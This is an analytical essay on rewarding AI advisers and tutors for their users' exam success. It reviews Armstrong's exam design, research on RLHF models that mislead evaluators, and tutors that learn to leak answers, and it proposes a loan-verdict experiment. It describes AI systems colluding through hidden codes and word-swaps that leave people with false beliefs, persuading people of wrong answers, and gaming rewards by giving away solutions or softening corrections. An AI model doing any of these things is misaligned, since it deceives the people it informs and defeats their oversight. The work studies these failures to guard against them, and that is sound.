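The pilot would impose no binding limits on development or use, so teams would have much less reason to cheat than under the full scheme. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors find few gaps in staff's understanding of their work, the pilot can't show whether there are few gaps or the audits missed them.

A shortcut baseline would help separate these explanations. The company could give engineers from another team the usual notice and any AI help they wanted, then have them pose as the contributors before auditors who don't know who did the work. If half of them passed, cramming and hidden help would be enough to pass about half the time. A project's own team could probably pass this way more often, because its members would already know something about the work.

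## An AI rewarded when its human passes an exam

In *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, proposed rewarding an AI whenever the person it advises passes an exam, as a way to get AI systems to inform people properly. The post reports no experiment, and its readers soon found a way for an AI to earn the reward without informing anyone.

Armstrong thinks it is fairly easy, in principle, to get an AI to make true statements, but a true statement can mislead or be hard to understand. An AI could truthfully report that a plan will reduce cancer without mentioning that this is because everyone will be dead. It could also report a true relationship between protein ratios that even an expert would struggle to interpret. Rewarding true statements prevents neither problem, so Armstrong looks at what the person can do afterwards. He argues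 that someone who has understood a subject can answer new questions about it.

### How the exam works

Suppose a bank's AI recommends raising the limit on borrowers' debt payments from 40% to 45% of income, and an employee must approve or reject the change. Armstrong's design would involve two other AI systems, an adviser and a translator.

1. The adviser and the translator start with the same information about the bank's customers, and so with the same probabilities for what would happen under the new limit.
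2. The bank generates a very large list of precise yes-or-no questions about those outcomes. On the starting information, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely for each one. The list also contains the negation of every question.
3. The adviser alone receives new evidence, such as the results of a regional trial, and revises its probabilities.
4. The adviser briefs the employee without knowing which question will come up.
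5. The bank draws one question at random, and the translator puts it into plain words. The translator hasn't seen the new evidence and has no contact with the employee.
6. The employee answers yes or no. If the answer is right, both AIs receive a reward.

The right answer is whatever follows from the adviser's revised probabilities, so the exam tests whether the employee has grasped what the adviser concluded. If the trial was badly run, the employee can pass while sharing the adviser's mistake.

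### What each safeguard blocks

If the list had only 20 questions, the adviser could have the employee memorise the answers. Nobody can memorise billions of answers, so an employee who would do well on any question from a list that long probably has some way of working the answers out. An exam can't include billions of questions, but asking one at random gives the adviser the same incentive as asking them all, because it has to prepare the employee for every question.

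A single answer can help train an AI, but it is weak evidence of whether the employee understands, since someone who understood nothing would be right half the time. If half of employees understand and get 95% of questions right, while the rest guess, there is only about a 66% chance that an employee who passes understands. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's exam is much longer and allows some "I don't know" answers. Armstrong's exam accepts only yes or no, so the AI earns the same reward whether the employee knew the answer or guessed it correctly.

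The translator is needed because people may not understand the questions on such a list. Armstrong notes that if people could understand them from the start, an AI could just answer them. One commenter struggled to think of any subject where a program could generate questions that people couldn't understand at first but could once they were put in plain words. The commenter's example of a question that stays obscure was whether the 2,356th parameter of a system will exceed 21.783 after a certain time.

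A translator that had the answer could include it in its wording. A translator allowed to talk to the employee at length could work out what the adviser had said, infer the answer and pass it on. In an earlier post, *Humans as a truth channel*, Armstrong points out that a person can carry information between two AIs without understanding any of it. The translator therefore gets neither the new evidence nor access to the employee. The possible answers are equally likely given the information it does have, so it has no answer to reveal.

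Pairing each question with its negation prevents a simpler shortcut. If the answer to 99% of the questions were "no", the adviser could just tell the employee to say "no" every time. Choosing evenly balanced questions isn't enough to prevent this, because the new evidence could settle most of them the same way at once. With the pairs, exactly half the answers are "yes" whatever the evidence shows, so an employee who always says "no" scores 50%.

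If the evidence makes "no" the right answer to 90% of the original questions, the employee could still score 90% by answering "no" to plain questions and "yes" to any that contain "not". To prevent this, the translator would have to make the original and negated versions hard to tell apart, for example by asking whether arrears will be "above 4%" in one version and "4% or lower" in the other.

An exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong makes it an occasional surprise. *Humans as a truth channel* suggests an exam after about one conversation in a thousand. The adviser's incentive stays the same as long as it can't tell which conversations will end in an exam. If it can tell, it could earn the full reward by informing people properly only in those conversations.

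### A memorised code

The best objection, raised in a comment on *True understanding comes from passing exams*, was that the adviser could compress its advice into a short string and have the person memorise it with a memory palace, a technique in which people imagine objects placed around a familiar building. Armstrong replied that the translator gets no information from the person, so it would have to explain how to use the string without having seen the string. The answer was that the translator could do this by turning the question about protein ratios into a question about whether the third object in the palace has a warm colour.

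At the bank, the adviser might have the employee picture a row of objects in which the third is an orange lamp. The bank then draws a question about whether arrears in the north will exceed 4%. The translator asks whether the third object has a warm colour, and the employee correctly says "yes" without thinking about arrears. The adviser didn't know the question, and the translator neither knew the answer nor met the employee, so neither has broken the design's rules.

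The translator needs only the rule that links questions to objects. It might work out this rule itself, because it has the same list and starting information as the adviser. Another commenter suggested that, in simple cases, designers could give the two AIs the same starting information by using an earlier copy of the adviser as the translator. The two AIs would then be more likely to arrive at the same rule.

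Armstrong conceded that the code could work if the person is "able and willing" to use it. He called it "rather brittle", because both AIs must know the exact sequence, and suggested designers might break it by making the AIs less certain about each other. He left open whether, with a list of billions of questions, memorised data would work better than something close to understanding. An employee would also notice being asked to memorise coloured objects instead of being told about loans.

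A code can look like an ordinary briefing. Suppose the adviser says "rise" whenever it means "fall", and the translator swaps the same two words in the questions. The adviser expects arrears to fall and tells the employee they will rise. The bank draws the question "Will arrears fall?", the translator asks "Will arrears rise?", and the employee says "yes", which counts as correct. The employee could get a perfect score while having every belief about arrears backwards, and then reject a change that the evidence supports.

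*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a similar result for a method of reading AI models. In this method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one model describes another model's internal state in English, and a partner reconstructs the state from the description. If the first model consistently relabels its words and the partner reverses the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same, but an outside reader would read false claims. The same reasoning applies to Armstrong's exam, with the translator reversing the relabelling. Such codes sometimes arise in training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found them in all five standard runs of an artificial test, and Denamganaï found signs of them in one of two released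 pairs.

### How much a person would have to memorise

A calculation shows how well a long list protects against codes. Suppose the list has N questions, each equally likely to have the answer "yes" or "no", and no answer gives any clue to another. To have a chance p of answering a random one correctly, the employee must remember at least

N × (1 − H(p)) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

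H(p) is the binary entropy, which measures how much uncertainty remains about an answer that someone gets right with probability p. It is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when p is 100%. Each question starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so what the employee remembers must supply at least 1 − H(p) bits about it. Because the questions are independent, these amounts add up. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues prove this minimum in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* and show that codes can come close to it.

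For p = 75%, H(p) is about 0.811, so 1,000 questions need 1,000 × (1 − 0.811), or about 189 bits. An employee who memorised 500 answers and guessed the rest would also average 75%, but would need to remember 500 bits. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) gives a version of the formula for unequal accuracies, in which each memorised answer requires one bit and each guess requires none. The best code is much shorter because it makes every answer somewhat reliable instead of making half of them certain.

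People can memorise codes of a useful length. In *Towards Reliable Storage of 56-bit Secrets in Human Memory*, Bonneau and Schechter (2014) taught people random 56-bit codes, presented as six words or 12 characters, through 90 logins to a website over up to two weeks. At least three days later, 88% recalled their code exactly, although 21% said they had written it down. At the same number of bits per word, 189 bits would be about 20 random words.

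| Independent questions on the list | Bits needed to score 75% | Highest possible score with 56 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 189 | 64% |
| 1 million | 189,000 | 50.4% |
| 1 billion | 189 million | 50.01% |

Armstrong is right that a long enough list of independent questions defeats memorisation. But a fixed quiz of 20 questions, which is closer to what an employer would set, gives no protection against it.

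Questions about a single subject are rarely independent, though, and answering related questions takes fewer bits. Suppose the bank operates in 20 regions, and arrears have a 50% chance of rising in each, independent of the others. The bank can choose any group of regions and ask whether arrears will rise in an odd number of them. There are more than a million such groups, and given only the starting information, yes and no are equally likely answers to each question, as Armstrong requires. Yet an employee can answer all of them by remembering just 20 bits, one for whether arrears will rise in each region.

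An employee who knows where arrears will rise can look for a cause, or reconsider the forecast when a large factory closes. Another employee might have memorised the colours of 20 objects, each red or blue, and the translator might ask whether an odd number of objects 2, 5 and 9 are red. Both employees remember 20 bits and answer every question correctly, but the second knows nothing about arrears. The calculation gives the same result for both because it measures how much they remember, regardless of what the information is about.

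A commenter made a similar objection to Armstrong, that an AI could compress a table of answers without conveying understanding. The reply was that the table has to run on a human mind, and understanding helps with that. Some philosophers also connect understanding with compression, including Wilkenfeld in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). *Why We Care about Understanding*, which Pierre Beckmann co-wrote, argues that understanding comes from predicting the world with models compact enough to store and pass on, and that people value it because it makes competence robust. The coloured objects fall short of that standard because, although they are compact and predict the right answers, they are useless once the translator is gone and the employee has to decide about the new limit.

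### Questions that miss what matters

Even an adviser that uses no code has little incentive to mention what matters most. One commenter pointed out that most of what the adviser learns from the new evidence could be unimportant to people. Someone might answer questions about it well and still not know about the few changes that matter. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem.

Suppose only three of 10,000 questions ask whether the new limit would break a consumer protection law. If the adviser explains everything else perfectly but never mentions the law, the employee still has a 99.985% chance of answering a random question correctly. A longer list protects against memorised answers but could make this problem worse, since trivial questions are easier to generate than important ones.

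Another suggestion in the comments was to have a third AI choose questions that the adviser can answer and the employee can't. The commenter thought the details were probably wrong, since the questions should be hard but not impossible. Choosing questions this way would aim the exam at gaps in the employee's knowledge, though not necessarily the important ones.

Four months later, *Understanding the important facts* (Armstrong, 2017) proposed that a person understands the important facts about an outcome if no short statement that improves their understanding would radically change how good or bad they think it is. An employee who would withdraw approval on hearing "this would be illegal" does not meet this condition.

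Armstrong saw that a true statement can also alarm people unnecessarily. In his example, a person learns that everyone in a future world is under the influence of "brain slugs", which turn out to be popular hats for storing backup memories. He therefore suggested allowing such statements if further informative ones would reverse their effect. This doesn't settle when to stop, because another statement might change the person's mind again. Somebody also has to find the statements, and the adviser, which knows the most, isn't rewarded for finding them.

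### Teaching, coding and leaking

An adviser trained with this reward could learn teaching, coding or leaking. Teaching gives the employee knowledge they can use outside the exam. Coding gives them something that works only with the translator's questions. Leaking gives them the answer to the question drawn, either because the adviser has found out which question is coming or because the translator has found out the answer. All three earn the same reward, so the bank would need other observations to tell them apart.

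| Observation | Teaching | Coding | Leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of people who had no briefing | About 50% | About 50% | Above 50%, if the translator gives answers away |
| Score when the bank draws a new question after the briefing | Holds up | Holds up | Falls, if the adviser knew the original question |
| Score when a separately built translator words the question | Holds up | Falls | Falls, if the original translator gave answers away |
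| Score when a person asks about the same subject in their own words | Holds up | Falls | Falls |

The new translator might word questions badly, which would lower scores even after good teaching. Dingeto faced the same doubt after replacing one model of a pair with a separately trained one. The replacement still relied on the true claims but no longer on the coded ones. If it had merely been a worse model, it would not have kept relying on the true claims. At the bank, a drop in scores on only certain topics would likewise point to a code, while a drop across all topics might mean only that the new translator is unclear.

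Learning theorists have tried to rule out codes by definition. They study how few examples a teacher needs to convey a concept. A teacher and learner could cheat by numbering all the examples and concepts, then using the fifth example to mean the fifth concept, whatever that example shows. In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) adopt a condition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996, that once a learner has reached the right conclusion, more true examples must not change it. According to *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026), this is still the most commonly accepted way to formalise the requirement that teacher and learner not collude.

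The bank could apply the idea by giving the employee more true facts about the loans after the briefing and checking whether right answers become wrong. This would expose an adviser that signals answers through which facts it mentions, because the extra facts would scramble the signal. It would miss signals sent with the coloured objects, because extra facts about loans don't affect them.

The condition also allows some conventions. In an example from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the concept is one of four pairs of numbers: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1. The teacher names one number, and the learner takes it to be the first of the pair. Since "1" fits two of the pairs, the learner needs the convention to choose between them. Even so, no further true information would change the learner's conclusion.

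Preventing codes may be easier than detecting them. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, argue that a teacher and student trained together can develop arbitrary codes, such as using a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog". They propose training the student on ordinary examples first, then training the teacher to suit that student. In the same way, the bank could train the translator on employees briefed by people, then leave it unchanged while the adviser is trained. The adviser could still exploit quirks in the translator's wording, but the two could no longer develop a code together.

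A single adviser could also teach the topics that are easy to explain, use a code for the rest and leak an answer when it gets the chance. The bank would therefore need to compare scores topic by topic, since a good average could hide the use of a code on the few topics needed to judge whether the new limit is safe.

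## Experiments that train a model on a person's approval or a student's success

Nobody appears to have used Armstrong's exam to train an AI, but researchers have trained models on two related rewards. One depends on whether people would approve a model's answer, and the other on whether a student can solve a problem after a session with an AI tutor.

### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve some wrong answers because they sound right, this training can reward the model for sounding right.

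Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

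For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

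| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, a higher error rate than random guessing would give. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

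In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programming task is closer to a comprehension test because evaluators devised their own checks. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had not seen those tests in training. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. One of the trained model's programs passed four tests and left the evaluator certain it was correct, but it failed nearly three-quarters of the full set. Training on two easy tests had apparently prepared the model for the kind of test people write when short of time.

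Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong outputs far less often than wrong outputs from the models trained on the human-like rewards.

### Faults in the training set-up

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training could explain much of this result. They had set out to build on the work, and became suspicious when their copies of the trained reading model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen's team had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

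The code suggested why. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the text. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that about 88% of the cut versions didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Training could still teach the model to argue better, but not to answer correctly when it lacked the information it needed.

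They then repeated the training with the general-preference reward and gave both models the full passage. This required a newer model that could handle longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up accuracy had stayed near 50% while the reward rose.

When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again while keeping the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing passages. The researchers didn't test the model and instructions separately, partly because each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days.

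The critique has two larger gaps. First, Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments. They found that the programming task's set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. Second, they showed none of their models' answers to people, and a model that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong.

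Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 72%, while the share of its wrong answers that people accept rises from 45% to 70%. People would then accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers, down from 22 or 23. Their approvals would be more reliable overall, but they would be less likely to catch any given wrong answer. The repeated experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the passage imitates a realistic judge. They had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for deception. They also said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

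The first argument is reasonable for overseers, who often approve a verdict without reading the whole file, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. An AI that prepares a loan verdict would normally have the whole application. People did accept more wrong answers from these particular models, but it is much less clear how often ordinary training would produce models like them.

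Neither study tested comprehension. Wen's evaluators said which answer was right, how sure they were and why, but the researchers used the reasons mainly to study how the models had misled people. They didn't ask anyone to apply the passage to a new question. A model trained on approval is rewarded when people believe a wrong answer, while one trained on quiz passes is rewarded only when people give the answers in the key, which might require it to teach them something.

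### Tutors that give away the answer

AI tutors trained on their students' success are a closer match. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor another language model in maths. The student model could solve each problem between 1% and 60% of the time by itself. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, it tried the problem again several times. The tutor's reward was

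reward = share of attempts solved − λ, if any judge objects to the tutoring

where λ is the size of the penalty. The judges were also AI models. They read the conversation and objected if the tutor gave away the solution or was otherwise unhelpful as a teacher. When no judge objected, the reward was simply the share solved.

The researchers trained tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems. A judge from a different family of models assessed how often the tutors gave away the solution.

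| Tutor | Conversations that gave away the solution | Rise in the student's solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| λ = 0 (no penalty) | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 points |
| λ = 1 | 18.4% | 24.7 points |
| λ = 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 points |
| λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. Sometimes it stated the answer outright, and sometimes it left only a trivial step, such as asking for 2 + 3. The largest penalty nearly eliminated this but reduced the improvement in solve rate by 15 points. Some of those 15 points did not reflect learning, because the student could still see the conversation during the second attempt and copy the answer. The tutor with the largest penalty still raised the solve rate by nearly twice as much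 as the untrained tutor.

The penalty works only as well as the judges detect giveaways. Suppose a student solves the problem every time when told the answer and 60% of the time when given hints. Telling earns 0.4 more than hinting before any penalty. If the judges detect a share c of giveaways and never object to good hints, telling still pays whenever

0.4 > c × λ

With λ at 0.5, hinting earns more reward than telling if the judges catch every giveaway, but less if they catch only half. An employer that penalised an assistant for feeding answers to overseers would have the same problem, because the assistant could earn more reward by hiding the answers better.

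An AI medical tutor learned the same shortcut in early experiments for *ClinTutor-R1* (2025). Developers rewarded the tutor when a group of students reached the correct diagnosis, and it learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon, which they called the "spoiler shortcut". With general rewards for educational quality, the tutor also sometimes softened or avoided corrections when a student suggested something dangerous, apparently because this made it seem pleasant.

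These tutors knew the problem their student would face. An assistant that briefs an overseer may not know the quiz questions, so it can't always supply the answers. But if an employer uses the same 20 questions every month, training could teach the assistant to include the answers in every briefing.

### Tests on a different problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledged that a later test of whether the student can transfer what it learned would be a better measure of learning. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built part of that test into the reward. They collected 8,671 pairs of maths problems that need the same steps but differ in their numbers or story. The tutor taught one problem, and the student then tried the other. During this test, the software replaced everything the tutor had written with the word "hidden", so the student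 could see only its own side of the conversation.

The tutor's reward was the student's improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, with a small reduction for long-winded tutoring. If the tutor said anything false or gave away the solution, it received a fixed penalty instead, regardless of how much the student improved.

The researchers left out one part at a time to see what each contributed, and tested the resulting tutors on 494 new problems. They also used a scoring model to compare the tutors' replies with those of human teachers in recorded lessons.

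| Training | Student's gain | Conversations that gave away the solution | Replies scored above the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem instead of a new one | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Students gained almost the same amount with each of the three tutors, although one tutor gave away the solution twice as often as another. Anyone who looked only at the students' scores would have rated the tutors about equally. Macina and colleagues explain that, with a new problem and hidden words, giving away the solution no longer raised the reward but didn't lower it either. Training therefore left the habit in place unless a gate lowered the reward for it.

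A fourth tutor, trained with its words left visible, gave away fewer solutions, but that result is unreliable because 40% of its conversations hit a length limit. The other comparisons are also tentative, because the researchers trained each version only once and used only one size of model.

Even when the tutor's words are hidden, any steps the tutor got the student to write out remain in the student's notes. The student can then put new numbers into those steps without knowing why they work. According to Macina and colleagues, the student's gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether it constructed an answer or copied it. A transfer question for overseers should therefore change which steps apply, not only the numbers. In the earlier loan example, one such question for an employee who has confused monthly payments with total debt is what happens if the bank spreads a loan over more years.

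The reward also discouraged tutors from gradually withdrawing their help and having students work alone, as good tutors do because it pays off over many problems. Each conversation covered only one problem, and the largest trained tutor stopped assigning independent work altogether. An assistant rewarded after a single quiz might likewise never help overseers learn to judge verdicts without its help. However, the largest tutor also asked students to justify their answers more than twice as often as before training, even though this was not part of the reward.

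Reported rates of giving away answers also depend heavily on the judge. Dinucu-Jianu's team found that their untrained model gave away the solution in 29% of conversations. Macina's team, using a different judge and set-up, reported 93% for the same model and 83% for a tutor from the 2025 project. The 5.4% in the earlier table is good evidence that the penalty had an effect, but not that giveaways were rare by every standard.

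### From simulated students to people

A tutor may learn the quirks of the one simulated student it trains with. *PEARL* (2026) checked for this by testing its trained tutor with other simulated students. The tutor's average teaching score still rose from 82.3 to 93.3 with one and from 78.6 to 93.5 with another. The tutor is therefore less likely to have adapted to a single student, but all these students were language models.

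*StudentSim* (2026) trained a chess tutor to advise a simulated student who had made a bad move. The tutor earned a reward if the student's revised move was better. Competitive chess players then rated advice from this tutor and two others, without knowing which tutor had written it. They preferred its advice to that of a tutor without this training and one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. Nobody measured whether the advice improved the players' chess.

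The best comparison for evidence on what people learn is a trial of AI tutors that weren't trained on students' results. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports this trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

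The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their books and notes. A second could use GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A third could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

| Practice with | Average practice score | Average exam score |
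|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each of the two AI rows is the average for books and notes plus that tool's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but students who used it did no better or worse on the exam than students without AI.

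The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered that question correctly only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which it made more and fewer mistakes, and concluded that the lower exam scores came mainly from students using it as a crutch, not from its mistakes. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had.

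A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but it would also have concluded that both were much better than books, which the exam results don't support. An employer would make the same error if overseers took their comprehension test with the assistant switched on. The trial doesn't show what happens when developers train an assistant on the scores, because nobody adjusted either tool in response to students' results.

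### The missing experiment

The simulated tutors give good reason to expect that an assistant rewarded for quiz passes would supply answers wherever the quiz allowed it. They don't show whether such an assistant would find subtler methods, such as the codes a rewarded adviser might use in Armstrong's exam, or whether those methods would work on people. A language model can reproduce anything in the conversation, while a human overseer forgets most of a briefing. Giving away answers may therefore be less effective with people than in these simulations, and persuasion might be more effective.

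An experiment could test this with loan verdicts. An AI reviews applications under a bank's lending rules, and an assistant briefs an overseer on each verdict. The overseer takes a five-question quiz without access to the briefing, then accepts or rejects the verdict. About a quarter of the verdicts should be wrong. These errors should be the AI's own where possible, since planted ones may be easier to catch.

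The researchers would start from one model and produce four assistants:

| Assistant | Reward in training | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The starting point |
| B | Overseer passes a quiz drawn from a fixed list of 20 questions | Whether a predictable quiz leads to gaming |
| C | Overseer passes a quiz written after the briefing | Whether new questions prevent it |
| D | As for C, with a penalty if a judge finds quiz answers in the briefing | Whether a penalty adds anything |

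A fifth group of overseers would read the verdicts without an assistant. A sixth would take the quiz without seeing the verdicts, to provide the shortcut baseline.

Training only with people would take too long. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had 10,000 training problems and simulated eight conversations for each, or 80,000 for one pass through the set. At ten minutes each, those conversations would take people more than 13,000 hours. Researchers would therefore have to train with simulated overseers, preferably several different ones. They could then select for success with real people by training eight versions of each rewarded assistant, trying them all on a few hundred people, and keeping the two whose users pass most often. Employers would be making the same kind of selection if they chose among commercial assistants by their staff's pass rates.

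New participants would then work with the finished assistants. After the usual quiz, they would answer transfer questions written by someone who had seen neither the quiz nor any briefing. Some of these questions should cover a different part of the lending rules. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a classroom trial that offers a model for this. It checked whether students helped with one unit succeeded on the next. Students helped by Google's LearnLM were about ten percentage points more likely to succeed than those given fixed hints.

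Participants would also judge a final set of verdicts with no assistant, once on the same day and again a week later. Compared with assistant A, the results might look like this:

| Usual quiz | Transfer questions | Wrong verdicts rejected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | More | The assistant taught people to judge the verdicts |
| Higher | Higher | No change | It taught the rules, but not how the AI goes wrong |
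| Higher | No change | No change | It prepared people only for the quiz |
| Higher | Lower | Fewer | It did the thinking for them, as GPT Base seems to have done |

If the quiz scores don't rise, the training has failed and the experiment provides no evidence about gaming. The researchers should also count how many correct verdicts people reject, since an assistant could raise the figures in the third column by making them suspicious of everything.

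The experiment needn't be very large. If people's transfer scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 250 per group. Two training runs with the same reward may produce different habits, and adding participants can't correct for that, so the researchers would need several assistants for each reward and would have to report how much those assistants vary.

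The researchers should also read the briefings, because Macina's tutors gave away solutions at very different rates while their students' scores barely differed. They must not use the transfer questions for training or for choosing between versions. Once they do, the questions become another quiz to prepare people for, and the researchers would have to write new ones.
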